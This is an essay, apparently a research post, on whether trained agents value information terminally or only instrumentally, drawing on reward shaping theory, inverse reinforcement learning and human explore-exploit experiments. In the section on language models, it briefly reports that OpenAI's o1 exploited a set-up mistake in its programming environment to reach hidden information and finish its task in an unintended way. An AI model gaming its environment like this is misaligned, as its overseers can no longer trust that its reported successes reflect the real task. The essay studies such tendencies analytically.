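A taste for reading signs can serve an agent's other goals if the occasional wasted walk loses it less than calculating each sign's value would. If one room in a thousand is bolted, this holds whenever a calculation loses the agent more than a thousandth of what a wasted walk does. But a habit would save the same effort, so the savings alone don't explain why selection would favor a terminal drive. The drive has an advantage over a habit only when the ways of getting information change but the information stays just as useful. If there is no sign, a sign-reading habit is useless, but an agent that wants to know where the prize is can learn to use a map or ask a guard.

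*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence for this advantage. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to produce rewards for agents. Each agent began its "lifetime" with a random policy and learned only from those rewards. The researchers then adjusted the network so that later agents would earn more task reward over their lifetimes. Only the reward network carried over from one lifetime to the next, so anything useful it learned had to take the form of a reward.

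In one environment, an invisible goal stayed in one place in a set of rooms for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. In another environment, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, object B 0 or less, and object C 0 or more. The network learned to encourage agents to try A and C once each, then return to whichever was better, and to avoid B throughout. When the values of two objects switched every 250 episodes, the network learned to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before each switch, which made the agent adapt faster.

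Zheng and colleagues compared the reward network with RL², which carries a whole policy from one task to the next. The inherited policy did better when nothing else changed, since its agents could already move around. But when they reversed the controls, swapping left with right and up with down, the inherited policy did badly, while new agents could still learn from the reward network. The network also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents with a different learning algorithm. A reward specifies an agent's goal, which can remain useful when the way to reach it changes.

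Yet the reward that emerged differed from plain curiosity in that it stopped encouraging exploration once the goal was found. The network could do this because it received the agent's entire history as input and had learned that each lifetime had only one goal. The hand-designed novelty bonuses that Zheng and colleagues tested kept encouraging exploration after that point, which hindered the agents. Selection favoured a reward for information only while information was useful, which is much closer to instrumental seeking than to a standing desire to know. A standing desire is more likely to emerge when information nearly always remains useful, or when the selecting process cannot reliably detect when it stops being useful.

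### What people expect of capable agents

The disagreement over whether capable AI systems will have a drive like curiosity is partly about which stage of their development matters. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that even an AI that starts with such a drive might replace it with a calculation of what information is worth, because that would be more efficient. This is plausible if the AI doesn't value the drive. But the supplement also argues that an AI that wants to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because that would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued finding things out for its own sake would have a reason to keep the drive. A footnote in the supplement allows for this by limiting the expected pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to seek information in an emotional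 way.

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks curiosity may never be needed. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which began as the reply to Soares about copied experience and shared learning, Gwern treats exploration as one more capability that training produces when it increases reward and not otherwise. A kitten has to play because an adult cat's brain can't be copied into it, but a robot cat could start with the skills of every earlier robot cat and would only need to adjust to small differences in its own body. This fits with Rentschler and Roberts's finding that repetition and memory determine whether exploring is useful. It also implies that the need to explore will differ between systems. An agent in a fixed, well-documented setting may have little to explore, while one that starts each job in an unfamiliar company has a lot.

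The reader who objected to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expects AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, unless developers make a considerable effort to avoid them, because such drives let a system improve through free self-play. Sorg and colleagues' results give both sides some support. A curiosity drive can help a great deal while an agent is limited, as every agent is early in training, but it helps less as the agent becomes able to plan. It then matters whether the drive survives once the agent no longer needs it. Designers might also add a curiosity drive deliberately. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes counts innate drives such as curiosity among the ways an AI's motives could come to differ from what its designers ultimately want.

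### How a means could become an end

Training could lead an agent to value something that was at first only a useful means, even if nobody adds a drive for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its predictions about learned goals on the heuristic that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. For example, many tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on them could keep reinforcing that goal. The keys and chests described earlier are a small-scale case.

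Information seems to fit this pattern at least as well as resources do. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which considers what goals an imagined future system called Agent-3 might develop, lists knowledge among the instrumentally convergent goals that could take hold in training. On this view, if nearly every training task rewards finding things out, instrumental convergence affects which goals an agent ends up with, as well as what it does once it has them.

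Ngo and colleagues suggest that training could make such goals broader if the broader versions are simpler for a network to represent. For example, training may favour "follow instructions" over "follow instructions in English". Similarly, "find out what is in the files" may be simpler to represent than "find out what is in the files if it could change what to do next". An agent that learned the broader version would keep reading files even when their contents could no longer affect what it did next.

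This argument is weaker when applied to information because, as the discussion of convergence showed, most facts are useless for most goals. Reward therefore correlates with useful information rather than with information in general. An agent that repairs software in training will succeed more often if it reads error logs, but not if it reads the staff rota. If reading the rota also uses up time the agent needs, training will discourage it. Training is then more likely to produce a set of narrow tendencies, such as wanting to see the log, which need not amount to a general desire for knowledge. The general desire becomes more likely if training tasks are varied, useful information turns up in unpredictable places, and looking in the wrong place carries almost no penalty.

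The argument also needs an explanation of why the agent would learn to value information rather than just acquire a habit of gathering it. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. A network trained on task reward could contain such predictions. Ngo and colleagues cite a finding that a language model has internal representations that act like the prediction errors of reinforcement learning. This suggests that something like learning from reward can take place inside a trained network, with its weights filling the role that evolution or a designer filled for the animal with the boxes. The finding does not show whether any network has come to treat information as a reward.

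### Language models

Language models can acquire curious behaviour before they are rewarded for exploring. They first learn to predict human writing, and Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the writers' goals and use them to imitate the writers. A model continuing a conversation in the voice of an inquisitive person will produce the questions that person would have asked, including questions whose answers have no use.

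Curiosity learned by imitating human writing is not quite cached information-seeking, because the model only had to predict the next words correctly, and gathering information never had to lead to reward. It isn't necessarily terminal either. An agent that valued information as an end would give something up to get it, and a model gives up nothing by writing that it would love to know more. Imitation might still produce terminal seeking if the model also acted like a curious person, putting time or effort into finding answers. But human writing also contains plenty of detectives, doctors and auditors who ask questions for a purpose and stop once they have what they need, and a model could learn from them to seek information instrumentally.

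Reinforcement learning on tasks then modifies what the model has already learned. Ngo and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 model came across a mistake in the set-up of its programming environment, which gave it access to hidden information and let it complete its task in an unintended way. If training rewarded a success like that, it would strengthen whatever led the model to look, whether a targeted search for a way to finish the task or a general habit of probing its surroundings. Tasks that reward only the final result, without penalizing the model for each file it opens, would do little to separate the two.

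Developers can also train curiosity on purpose, as part of a model's character, rather than have it arise as a side effect of learning to do tasks well. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models includes curiosity among the traits the company wants Claude to have. Ngo and colleagues note that some language models change their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data, so text that describes a model as curious might make it, or its successors, behave more curiously.

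Naming curiosity as a trait to train doesn't determine what kind of information-seeking the training produces. Evaluators can reward a model for asking good follow-up questions or pursuing an interesting tangent, but because they see only what the model writes and does, the same reward could reinforce an enthusiastic manner, a habit of asking questions when the conversation invites them, or a desire for answers strong enough to compete with the model's task. A model that learned only the manner could talk enthusiastically about beetles and still leave a folder of staff emails unopened while repairing billing software.

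## Why the same choices fit both explanations

Training can produce either motive, so an observer has to judge from what the agent does, and most of what an information-seeking agent does is weak evidence. Suppose an observer gives a 10 per cent probability to an agent's having a terminal motive, and then sees it read a sign that helps it find the prize. Suppose also that an agent with a terminal motive reads such signs 99 per cent of the time, and an agent without one 90 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a terminal motive is now

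(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11

Ten such observations, treated as independent, would raise it only to about 22 per cent.

Suppose instead that the observer sees the agent give something up to read a sign that is useless to it. If agents with a terminal motive do this 90 per cent of the time and other agents 5 per cent, one observation raises the probability that this agent has a terminal motive from 10 to about 67 per cent.

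The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which has to cover all agents without a terminal motive, including cached seekers. If one in five of these agents is a cached seeker that reads useless signs 90 per cent of the time, the figure for the whole group is 22 per cent, and the probability of a terminal motive rises only to about 31 per cent.

### A bonus that changes no choice

In some cases the two explanations have exactly equal likelihoods, so no number of observations can distinguish them. The proof comes from work on reward shaping, which means adding extra reward to guide an agent's learning. Klassen (2016) gives an example of shaping that goes wrong, in which a bicycle loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle does better by riding in circles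 than by arriving. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle similarly circled near its starting point.

The remedy is to subtract 3 for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved a general version. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

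F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. They also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward may make a different policy optimal in some environment.

The same result holds for an agent that plans over belief states. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) used potential-based shaping to help compute how an insect should search for the source of a smell, given its beliefs about where the source is. The simulated insect earned a reward only for finding the source. The paper compared it with insects following infotaxis, a rule that picks the move expected to yield the most information about the source's location. Infotaxis produces the zigzag flight across the wind seen in real moths, but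 the zigzags alone don't show that a moth wants information for its own sake, because an insect that wants only to reach the source also has to search. The policy computed for that goal found the source faster than infotaxis did.

To apply the theorem to a taste for knowledge, let H_t be the entropy of the agent's beliefs at step t, which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 at certainty. Let k be the weight of the taste, and set the potential to −kH. The bonus at each step is then k[H_t − γH_{t+1}], and its discounted total is

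k[H_0 − γH_1] + γk[H_1 − γH_2] + γ²k[H_2 − γH_3] + … = kH_0

The terms after kH_0 cancel in pairs, leaving kH_0, which depends only on the agent's initial uncertainty. The bonus therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, so an optimal agent makes the same choices with or without it.

The bonus gives the agent no reason to learn sooner, even though it looks like a reward for learning. Suppose that the sign gives the building's age, that two ages are equally likely, and that k is 3 and γ is 0.9. The agent receives 3 at the step when it learns the age and 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 at every step it spends uncertain. If it learns the age later, the extra 0.3 bonuses exactly offset the discounting of the 3.

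| When the agent learns the age | Total from k[H_t − γH_{t+1}] | Total from k[H_t − H_{t+1}] |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 3 | 3 |
| Ten steps later | 3 | 1.05 |
| Never | 3 | 0 |

If walking to the sign subtracts 1 and the agent has no other use for the age, an agent with the first bonus walks past. It is not a terminal seeker by the definition used so far, since it would give up nothing to know the age. Under Schroeder's theory, which identifies desire with what functions as a reward, the agent might still want knowledge, even though no choice could reveal that desire.

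The bonus could affect an agent that is still learning the best policy, but even then its effect would be hard to detect. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with different estimates of what its actions are worth. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically throughout training. An agent that seems to value information for its own sake could therefore have started with optimistic estimates of the reward that information leads to.

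### Where a taste for knowledge can show

The last column of the table shows a plain information-gain bonus, k[H_t − H_{t+1}], which lacks the discount factor inside the brackets. Its discounted total is

kH_0 − k(1 − γ)[H_1 + γH_2 + γ²H_3 + …]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. The bonus therefore equals the same constant as before, minus k times a discounted average of the agent's remaining uncertainty. In the example, the agent effectively loses 0.3 for every step in which it doesn't know the building's age.

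Only this penalty can make the agent choose differently from one without the bonus. It gives the agent a reason to accept a loss to learn something sooner, or to learn it at all. With the numbers above, reading the sign at once gains 3 − 1 = 2 compared with never reading it, so this agent reads it. When information is useful, an agent without the bonus also has reason to get it early, because a delayed prize counts for less. The two agents then choose differently only if the penalty changes a decision that was otherwise close.

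A patient agent cares less about when it learns. An agent that waits ten steps to learn the age loses about 1.95 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.29 when γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, the two bonuses are identical and the agent loses nothing by waiting, but an agent that never learns the age still misses the full 3.

### Assumptions, and episodes that end

The cancellation requires entropy to stay below some fixed limit, so that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Entropy has such a limit whenever the agent is choosing among a finite number of hypotheses. The weight k must stay fixed, and the bonus must use the same γ as the agent's discounting. The agent must also choose optimally and have no last step.

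The last condition fails in most experiments. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the correction for an episode of N steps, which here turns the total into

kH_0 − kγ^N H_N

The agent now has a reason to be certain of the building's age when the episode ends. In a ten-step episode, ending without knowing the age loses 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05, slightly more than the 1 lost by walking to the sign, so the agent should read the sign. In an eleven-step episode, the loss from not knowing is about 0.94, so the agent should walk past. An experimenter could therefore detect a bonus in short episodes that would never show in long ones.

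Designers can remove the leftover term by setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. With the potential set to zero, the last shaping reward for the agent at the sign is calculated as if its uncertainty had vanished, whether or not it read anything.

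### Shaping what an agent knows

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) develops this into a general theory of exploration bonuses. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats learning as a decision problem. Its states record the agent's situation and everything it has observed, so a potential can depend on what the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best way of exploring unchanged in every environment if and only if it has the potential-based form over these states. They note that information gain has this form only when γ is 1.

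One paper questions setting potentials to zero at the end of an episode when the potential measures information, because what an agent learned in one episode may still be useful in the next. It proves instead that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus does no lasting harm if its potential never falls and has an upper limit. The number of different things the agent has tried is one such potential.

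In one experiment, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. One version of the agent received a potential-based bonus that depended on how many different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than an agent with no bonus, found the right one and then kept pulling it. Another version received a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by the entropy of its last ten pulls. It kept alternating between the right lever and the others because varied pulls still earned the bonus. Both versions explored widely early in training, so someone who watched only that part could not have said which would stop.

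According to Lidayan and colleagues, designers can convert virtually any exploration bonus to the potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. So knowing that a designer rewarded an agent for learning is not enough to conclude that the best policy under that reward gives anything up for knowledge. They also prove that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some possible environment. A taste for knowledge that affects an agent's choices must therefore be able to show in some environment, though not necessarily one the observer has seen.

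### Working back from choices to goals

The shaping theorem starts from a reward and describes the resulting behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that the main difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

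*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about an agent's reward, even with unlimited data from one environment. If an agent always acts optimally, we can infer from its choices which actions are best, but not by how much. Whatever value we assign to each state, and whatever shortfall to each inferior action, some reward fits those numbers and produces the same choices.

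An agent's mistakes can give more evidence of what it values. Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^{βA}, where A compares an action's value with that of the best action and β sets how reliable the agent is. When the odds are even and both doors are unbolted, reading the sign first is worth 9 to an agent that cares only about prizes, and guessing is worth 5. If these are the only two options and β is 0.5, the agent reads the sign about 88 per cent of the time. If it also values knowing the building's age at 3, the gap grows from 4 to 7 and it reads the sign about 97 per cent of the time. A long enough record of mistakes could therefore reveal the extra 3 it places on knowing the age.

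An observer would have to know β to draw that conclusion, however. An agent that cares only about prizes but has a β of 0.875 also reads about 97 per cent of the time, so in this room choosing more consistently can produce the same behaviour as valuing information for its own sake.

Even if the observer knows β, the agent's choices don't reveal potential-based bonuses, because these add the same amount to the value of every action available in a given state. Choices also don't reveal rewards that average out. If an agent enjoyed seeing the arrow point left exactly as much as it disliked seeing it point right, and both were equally likely, these rewards would not affect whether it looked. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that richer data from the same setting does not remove the ambiguity about potentials, and that resolving it requires restricting the form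 of the reward.

### Changing the environment

An observer can watch an agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goals. The first remains however many environments the observer tries, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes the agent's choices in any environment. The second exists only because the observer has not yet seen the agent in an environment where its possible goals would lead to different actions.

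They show that an experimenter with complete control of the environment can eliminate the second kind. The experimenter first uses pairwise choices to find the states the agent likes most and least. For every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

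Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version in which the experimenter could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best inference they obtained from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 about at least one square. Testing the agent in a series of mazes reduced the error. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback within one environment can leave ambiguity.

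In the room with the doors, further tests shrink the set of possible goals. Let v be how much the agent values knowing the building's age. With both doors unbolted, reading is worth 9 + v and guessing is worth 5, so if the agent reads, we learn only that v is above −4, and the agent might even dislike knowing the age. With the left door bolted, reading is worth 4 + v and going straight to the right door is worth 5, so if the agent reads, v is above 1. The experimenter can then lengthen the walk. If the agent still reads when the walk subtracts 2 but not when it subtracts 4, v is between 2 and 4, and each further test can halve the range.

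### What varied environments leave open

Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on which state the agent is in. This excludes potential-based bonuses, which depend on two successive states and leave the agent's choices unchanged in every environment. Changing how the agent discounts can expose them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for agents whose choices are noisy in a particular way, seeing the same reward at work under two different discount factors resolves the ambiguity. For the bonus on entropy, suppose the γ inside it stays at 0.9 while the agent starts to discount at rate δ. The total becomes

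kH_0 + k(δ − 0.9)[H_1 + δH_2 + δ²H_3 + …]

With k at 3 and δ at 0.8, never learning the building's age brings 1.5 and learning it at once brings 3, so the agent would now walk to the sign. If δ were 0.95, never learning would bring 6, and the agent would avoid the sign even if the walk itself carried no penalty. An experimenter might lower δ to 0.8 by giving each episode a one-in-nine chance of ending after every step, because later rewards would then count for less. This works only if the bonus doesn't adjust too.

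Amin and Singh's method is also hard to use to test for a taste for knowledge. It lets the experimenter move the agent between any two states, but an experimenter cannot move an agent from ignorance to certainty without showing it something, and cannot easily move it back. Experimenters can instead vary what the agent gives up to get information and whether the information has any use. When the information is meant to be useless, they also have to ensure that the agent believes it is, because an agent that expects the bolt to come off will choose as if it were still in the old environment.

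The most important assumption in inferring a reward from behaviour is that the agent chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes any biases and mistakes. If the planner can be anything, then for any reward there is a planner that would produce the observed behaviour. Observing the agent in new environments may not help, because the planner can be irrational there too.

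One would expect simplicity to rule out the stranger pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, because some of the simplest descriptions of an agent are ones that nobody would accept. Applied to the agent at the sign, they include these:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing has any value | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |
| Doing exactly what the agent does has value | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
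| Doing exactly what the agent does is bad | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these descriptions reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, in both bolted and unbolted rooms, and takes barely more information to write down than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the agent's goal and its skill at pursuing that goal also makes a sensible description barely longer. An agent that wants prizes and pursues them well behaves exactly like one that hates prizes and is equally bad at avoiding them.

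The result depends on how one measures simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" programming language to measure it. They also conjecture that the descriptions people would accept are more complex. This conjecture rests largely on how intricate human biases are, and a small trained network may have a simpler psychology.

The problem is worse for trained agents than for people in another respect. The account in the table's first row is absurd for a person, but it nearly describes a cached seeker, so an observer of trained agents has to take it seriously.

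Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people often agree about one another's goals because they share such assumptions without having learned them from observation. Their theorem covers inference from behaviour alone. An investigator studying a trained agent may also know what the training rewarded and be able to examine the network. Either kind of evidence could make one pair of reward and planner much more plausible than another that predicts the same choices.

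## Behavioural tests, and what they show in people and animals

An experimenter can learn a lot about an agent's goals by changing its situation, given a few modest assumptions about how it chooses. Suppose the agent at the sign is an instrumental, terminal, cached or mistaken seeker. The mistaken seeker wants only the prize but wrongly believes the sign will help it get the prize. As before, the prize is worth 10 and walking to the sign subtracts 1. The terminal seeker wants the prize and also values knowing the building's age, which the sign gives, at 3.

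### Five changes to the situation

The simplest change is to make the information useless by bolting the left door. As in the earlier examples, the instrumental seeker then skips the sign, while the terminal and cached seekers still read it. The mistaken seeker may expect the bolt to come off before it has to choose. If it gives this probability q, it values the sign at 5q and walks over whenever q is above 0.2. An agent that reads the useless sign could therefore be a terminal, cached or mistaken seeker.

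The experimenter can also move the sign further away, so that the agent takes a loss by walking to read it. With the left door bolted, the instrumental seeker accepts no loss, while the terminal seeker and a mistaken seeker with q at 0.6 both accept a loss of up to 3. The last two differ when both doors are unbolted. The sign then helps either agent get the prize, which is worth 5, so the mistaken seeker accepts a loss of up to 5 and the terminal seeker up to 8. A cached seeker's limit depends on its training. If it trained on walks of many lengths with both doors unbolted, it may have learned to walk whenever the loss is below 5, and it will still do so when the left door is bolted. The four agents then have four different pairs of limits, but the experimenter has to know how much the agent values the prize to recognise them.

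Information also becomes useless when the agent has no time left to use it. Take the earlier choice between the familiar option, worth 0.6, and the untried one, worth 1 or 0 at even odds. Once the agent has tried the second option, it can expect 0.8 from each later choice instead of 0.6. With n choices left, the information is therefore worth 0.2(n − 1) to an agent that cares only about reward. If the agent also values knowing at k, the total is

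0.2(n − 1) + k

This is a straight line, and its value is k when n is 1. Trying the unknown option on the last choice gives up an expected 0.1, so a terminal seeker does it if k is above 0.1. A mistaken seeker that has lost count does it too. A cached seeker trained only on long games will probably also explore on its last choice. One trained on games of many lengths may have learned to stop exploring near the end, in which case it will look like an instrumental seeker.

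Another change is to supply the answer by a different route, such as a notice at the entrance that repeats everything on the sign. The instrumental, terminal and mistaken seekers then gain nothing by walking to the sign, because they already know what it says. The cached seeker still walks there, because the sign triggers its routine whether or not it already knows the answer. This separates terminal from cached seekers, which behave alike in the bolted room. It is a practical version of the guarantee that Ward and colleagues use to define intention.

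The test works only if the agent takes in the notice. The experimenter can check this by unbolting both doors, blocking the way to the sign and seeing whether the agent opens the correct door. The agent also has to trust the notice, or it has a good reason to check the sign. If training included similar notices, a cached seeker may have learned to skip the sign when it sees one. A terminal seeker might still walk to the sign if it valued finding things out more than knowing them, like someone who enjoys crosswords and doesn't want to be told the answers.

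The last change gives the agent a new way to get the information, one that training never rewarded. The experimenter removes the sign, keeps the left door bolted and installs a button that makes a loudspeaker announce the information the sign used to show. A terminal seeker that understands the button presses it. The instrumental seeker doesn't, because it has no use for the announcement, and neither does the cached seeker, because it has no routine for buttons. The mistaken seeker presses it, hoping to learn which door to open. An agent may ignore the button only because it doesn't understand it, so ignoring it is weak evidence unless the agent presses it when the information is useful. An agent that likes novelty may press any new button, so the room should also have one that plays a meaningless tone.

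| Test | Instrumental | Terminal | Cached | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the information useless | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Put a price on useless information | Pays nothing | Pays what knowing is worth to it | Pays what it learned to pay in training | Pays what it thinks the use is worth |
| Leave no time to use it | Stops | Continues | Depends on training | Continues if it has lost count |
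| Supply the answer another way | Stops | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Offer a new source of useless information | Ignores it | Uses it | Ignores it | Uses it |

No single test is enough, because each row has at least two agents that can behave alike. An agent that reads the useless sign but skips it when a notice gives the same facts is either terminal or mistaken. To find out which, the experimenter can offer it 0.1 to give up the left door for good. A terminal seeker that knows the door won't open accepts, and still reads the sign. A mistaken seeker with q at 0.6 refuses, because it expects 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 if it keeps the left door and only 5.1 if it gives it up.

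Repeating the test also helps if the agent is still learning. An agent that mistakenly expects the bolt to come off should eventually notice that it never does, and a routine that no longer leads to reward should weaken, but a terminal seeker has no such reason to stop.

### People with one choice left

These tests are useful to try on people, because people can say whether they feel curious. Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014). The task varies how long people have to use what they learn. Players choose between two slot machines that pay from 1 to 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, which is higher for one machine than for the other. The computer dictates the first four choices of each game. In half the games, the player must try one machine once and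 the other three times, and so knows less about the machine played once. The player then gets either one or six free choices, and the screen shows how many.

In many studies of exploration, people tend to choose whichever machine has paid better, so they soon know more about it. An observer then can't tell whether someone who picks the other machine wants information or is choosing carelessly. The Horizon Task avoids this problem by dictating the early choices, so that how much the player knows about each machine at the first free choice doesn't depend on how well it has paid.

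Leaving aside any preference for left or right, the researchers model that choice as

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(ΔR + A)/σ})

where p is the probability of choosing the less familiar machine, ΔR is its average payout so far minus the other machine's, and σ measures the randomness of the player's choices. A is the information bonus, in points. A player whose bonus is 8 is equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one has paid 8 points less.

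With six choices left, Wilson and colleagues' players chose the less familiar machine about half the time when it had paid 8 points less. Of the 30 players, 25 had a larger bonus with six choices left than with one. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 169,376 games played by 1,392 people and again found a larger bonus with six choices left. The average increase was about 0.4 of the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the effect is reliable, but many people don't show it.

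The increase shows that people seek information partly because they can use it. It doesn't show that this is their only reason, because a terminal seeker that also wanted points would show the same increase. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best possible player would have a bonus of 3 with six choices left and 0 with one. People's bonus with six choices left is often larger than 3, but they may overestimate how useful the information will be. The bonus with one choice left is a better test of terminal seeking, because the information then has no use in the game.

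On average, that bonus seems to be small. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested 82 students. With one choice left, the students chose the less familiar machine 51.5 per cent of the time, which is less than one standard error above an even split. With six left, they chose it 54.9 per cent of the time, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Individual students varied widely, choosing the less familiar machine between 19 and 84 per cent of the time with one choice left. Phelps and colleagues also found that older adults had a lower bonus than younger adults, both with one choice left and with six. The information was useless to both groups when one choice remained, so something other than usefulness must affect the choice.

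Players may prefer the less familiar machine because they are optimistic, rather than because they value information. Suppose a player has played one machine once and another three times, both have paid an average of 50 points, and the player expected machines to pay about 60. If the player gives this expectation as much weight as one play, the estimate is (50 + 60)/2 = 55 for the machine played once and (150 + 60)/4 = 52.5 for the machine played three times. The player then prefers the less familiar machine by 2.5 points, even without valuing information. A player who expected 40 would prefer the familiar machine by the same amount. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, found that their model had difficulty separating such expectations from an information bonus.

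Attitudes to risk also affect these choices. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues expected people who care less about the future to explore less when they had six choices left. These people did show less directed exploration, measured as the difference between the two kinds of game, but the link seemed to come from their behaviour with one choice left. This suggests that they were more drawn to the uncertain machine even when they couldn't use what they learned, perhaps because they were more willing to take risks. An aversion to uncertainty can instead hide a taste for information. A person who valued information at 3 points and disliked uncertainty by 3 points would have a bonus of 0. Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, treat choices in one-choice games as a measure of people's basic attitude to uncertainty. In their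 study, 21 per cent of 108 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder almost never chose the less familiar machine, even when it was clearly better.

A bonus that remains with one choice left could also be a habit carried over from longer games, which the researchers mix in with the short ones. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in 25 people. This reduced the bonus by about 4.8 points with six choices left, but had no clear effect with one. The result gives some reason to treat the useful and useless cases separately, because the brain may use a partly separate process to seek information for later use.

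People also explore more at random when they have more choices left. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict players' choices, to see whether this apparent randomness followed a pattern that simpler models had missed. The networks predicted about 81 per cent of choices in one-choice games but only 73 per cent of first choices in six-choice games. Unmeasured factors, such as boredom or where players were looking, may explain some of the extra variation. Even so, counting how often someone tries an unfamiliar option would overstate how much information they were seeking. The same caution applies to language models, which researchers have also tested on this task.

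### Offering to pay for a useless answer

In the Horizon Task, players may prefer a machine both for its payout and for what they can learn from it. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this by selling the information separately. In it, 180 people played students applying to two schools. School A paid 30 Australian dollars. School B was equally likely to pay 40 or 10, and before admissions began, students could pay to learn which.

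A student who is certain to have a choice of schools gains 5 dollars on average from finding out what school B pays. Without the information, the student should choose school A and get 30. With it, the student takes B when it pays 40 and A when it doesn't, for an average of 35. If A has a place for the student with probability p, the information is worth 5p. When p is 0, the student goes to B whatever it pays, so the information is useless.

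In one round, Artemov and Pan told everyone that their chance of getting into A was 0. About 17 per cent were still willing to pay something to learn what B would pay. Most of these offers never led to a payment, but participants had a reason to take them seriously because the computer chose one round at random to count for real money. A student sent to B would find out what it paid anyway, so paying for the information would only let them learn it sooner.

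If these offers came from a stable taste for information worth k dollars, the same people should have been willing to pay 5p + k when the information was useful. An extra dollar offered for useless information would then go with an extra dollar offered for useful information. Artemov and Pan found an increase of about 44 cents instead. A positive relationship is consistent with a terminal motive, and imprecise measurement would make the estimate too low. But people who didn't understand the task might also make high offers in both situations.

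Misunderstanding was common in the experiment. The people who offered money for useless information also strayed further from the best offers when the information was useful. Participants bought too much information early in the 15 practice rounds, but this tendency faded. Some of the early buying was therefore probably a mistake, although it was also cheap, since practice rounds paid nothing. The 17 per cent made their offers after this practice, and the experimenters had told them directly that they had no chance of getting into A. Confusion is therefore less likely to explain all of the offers, but a small offer could still be a mistake. To check, an experimenter could ask these people to predict which school they would attend, then tell them what B would pay and see whether they still wanted to pay for the information.

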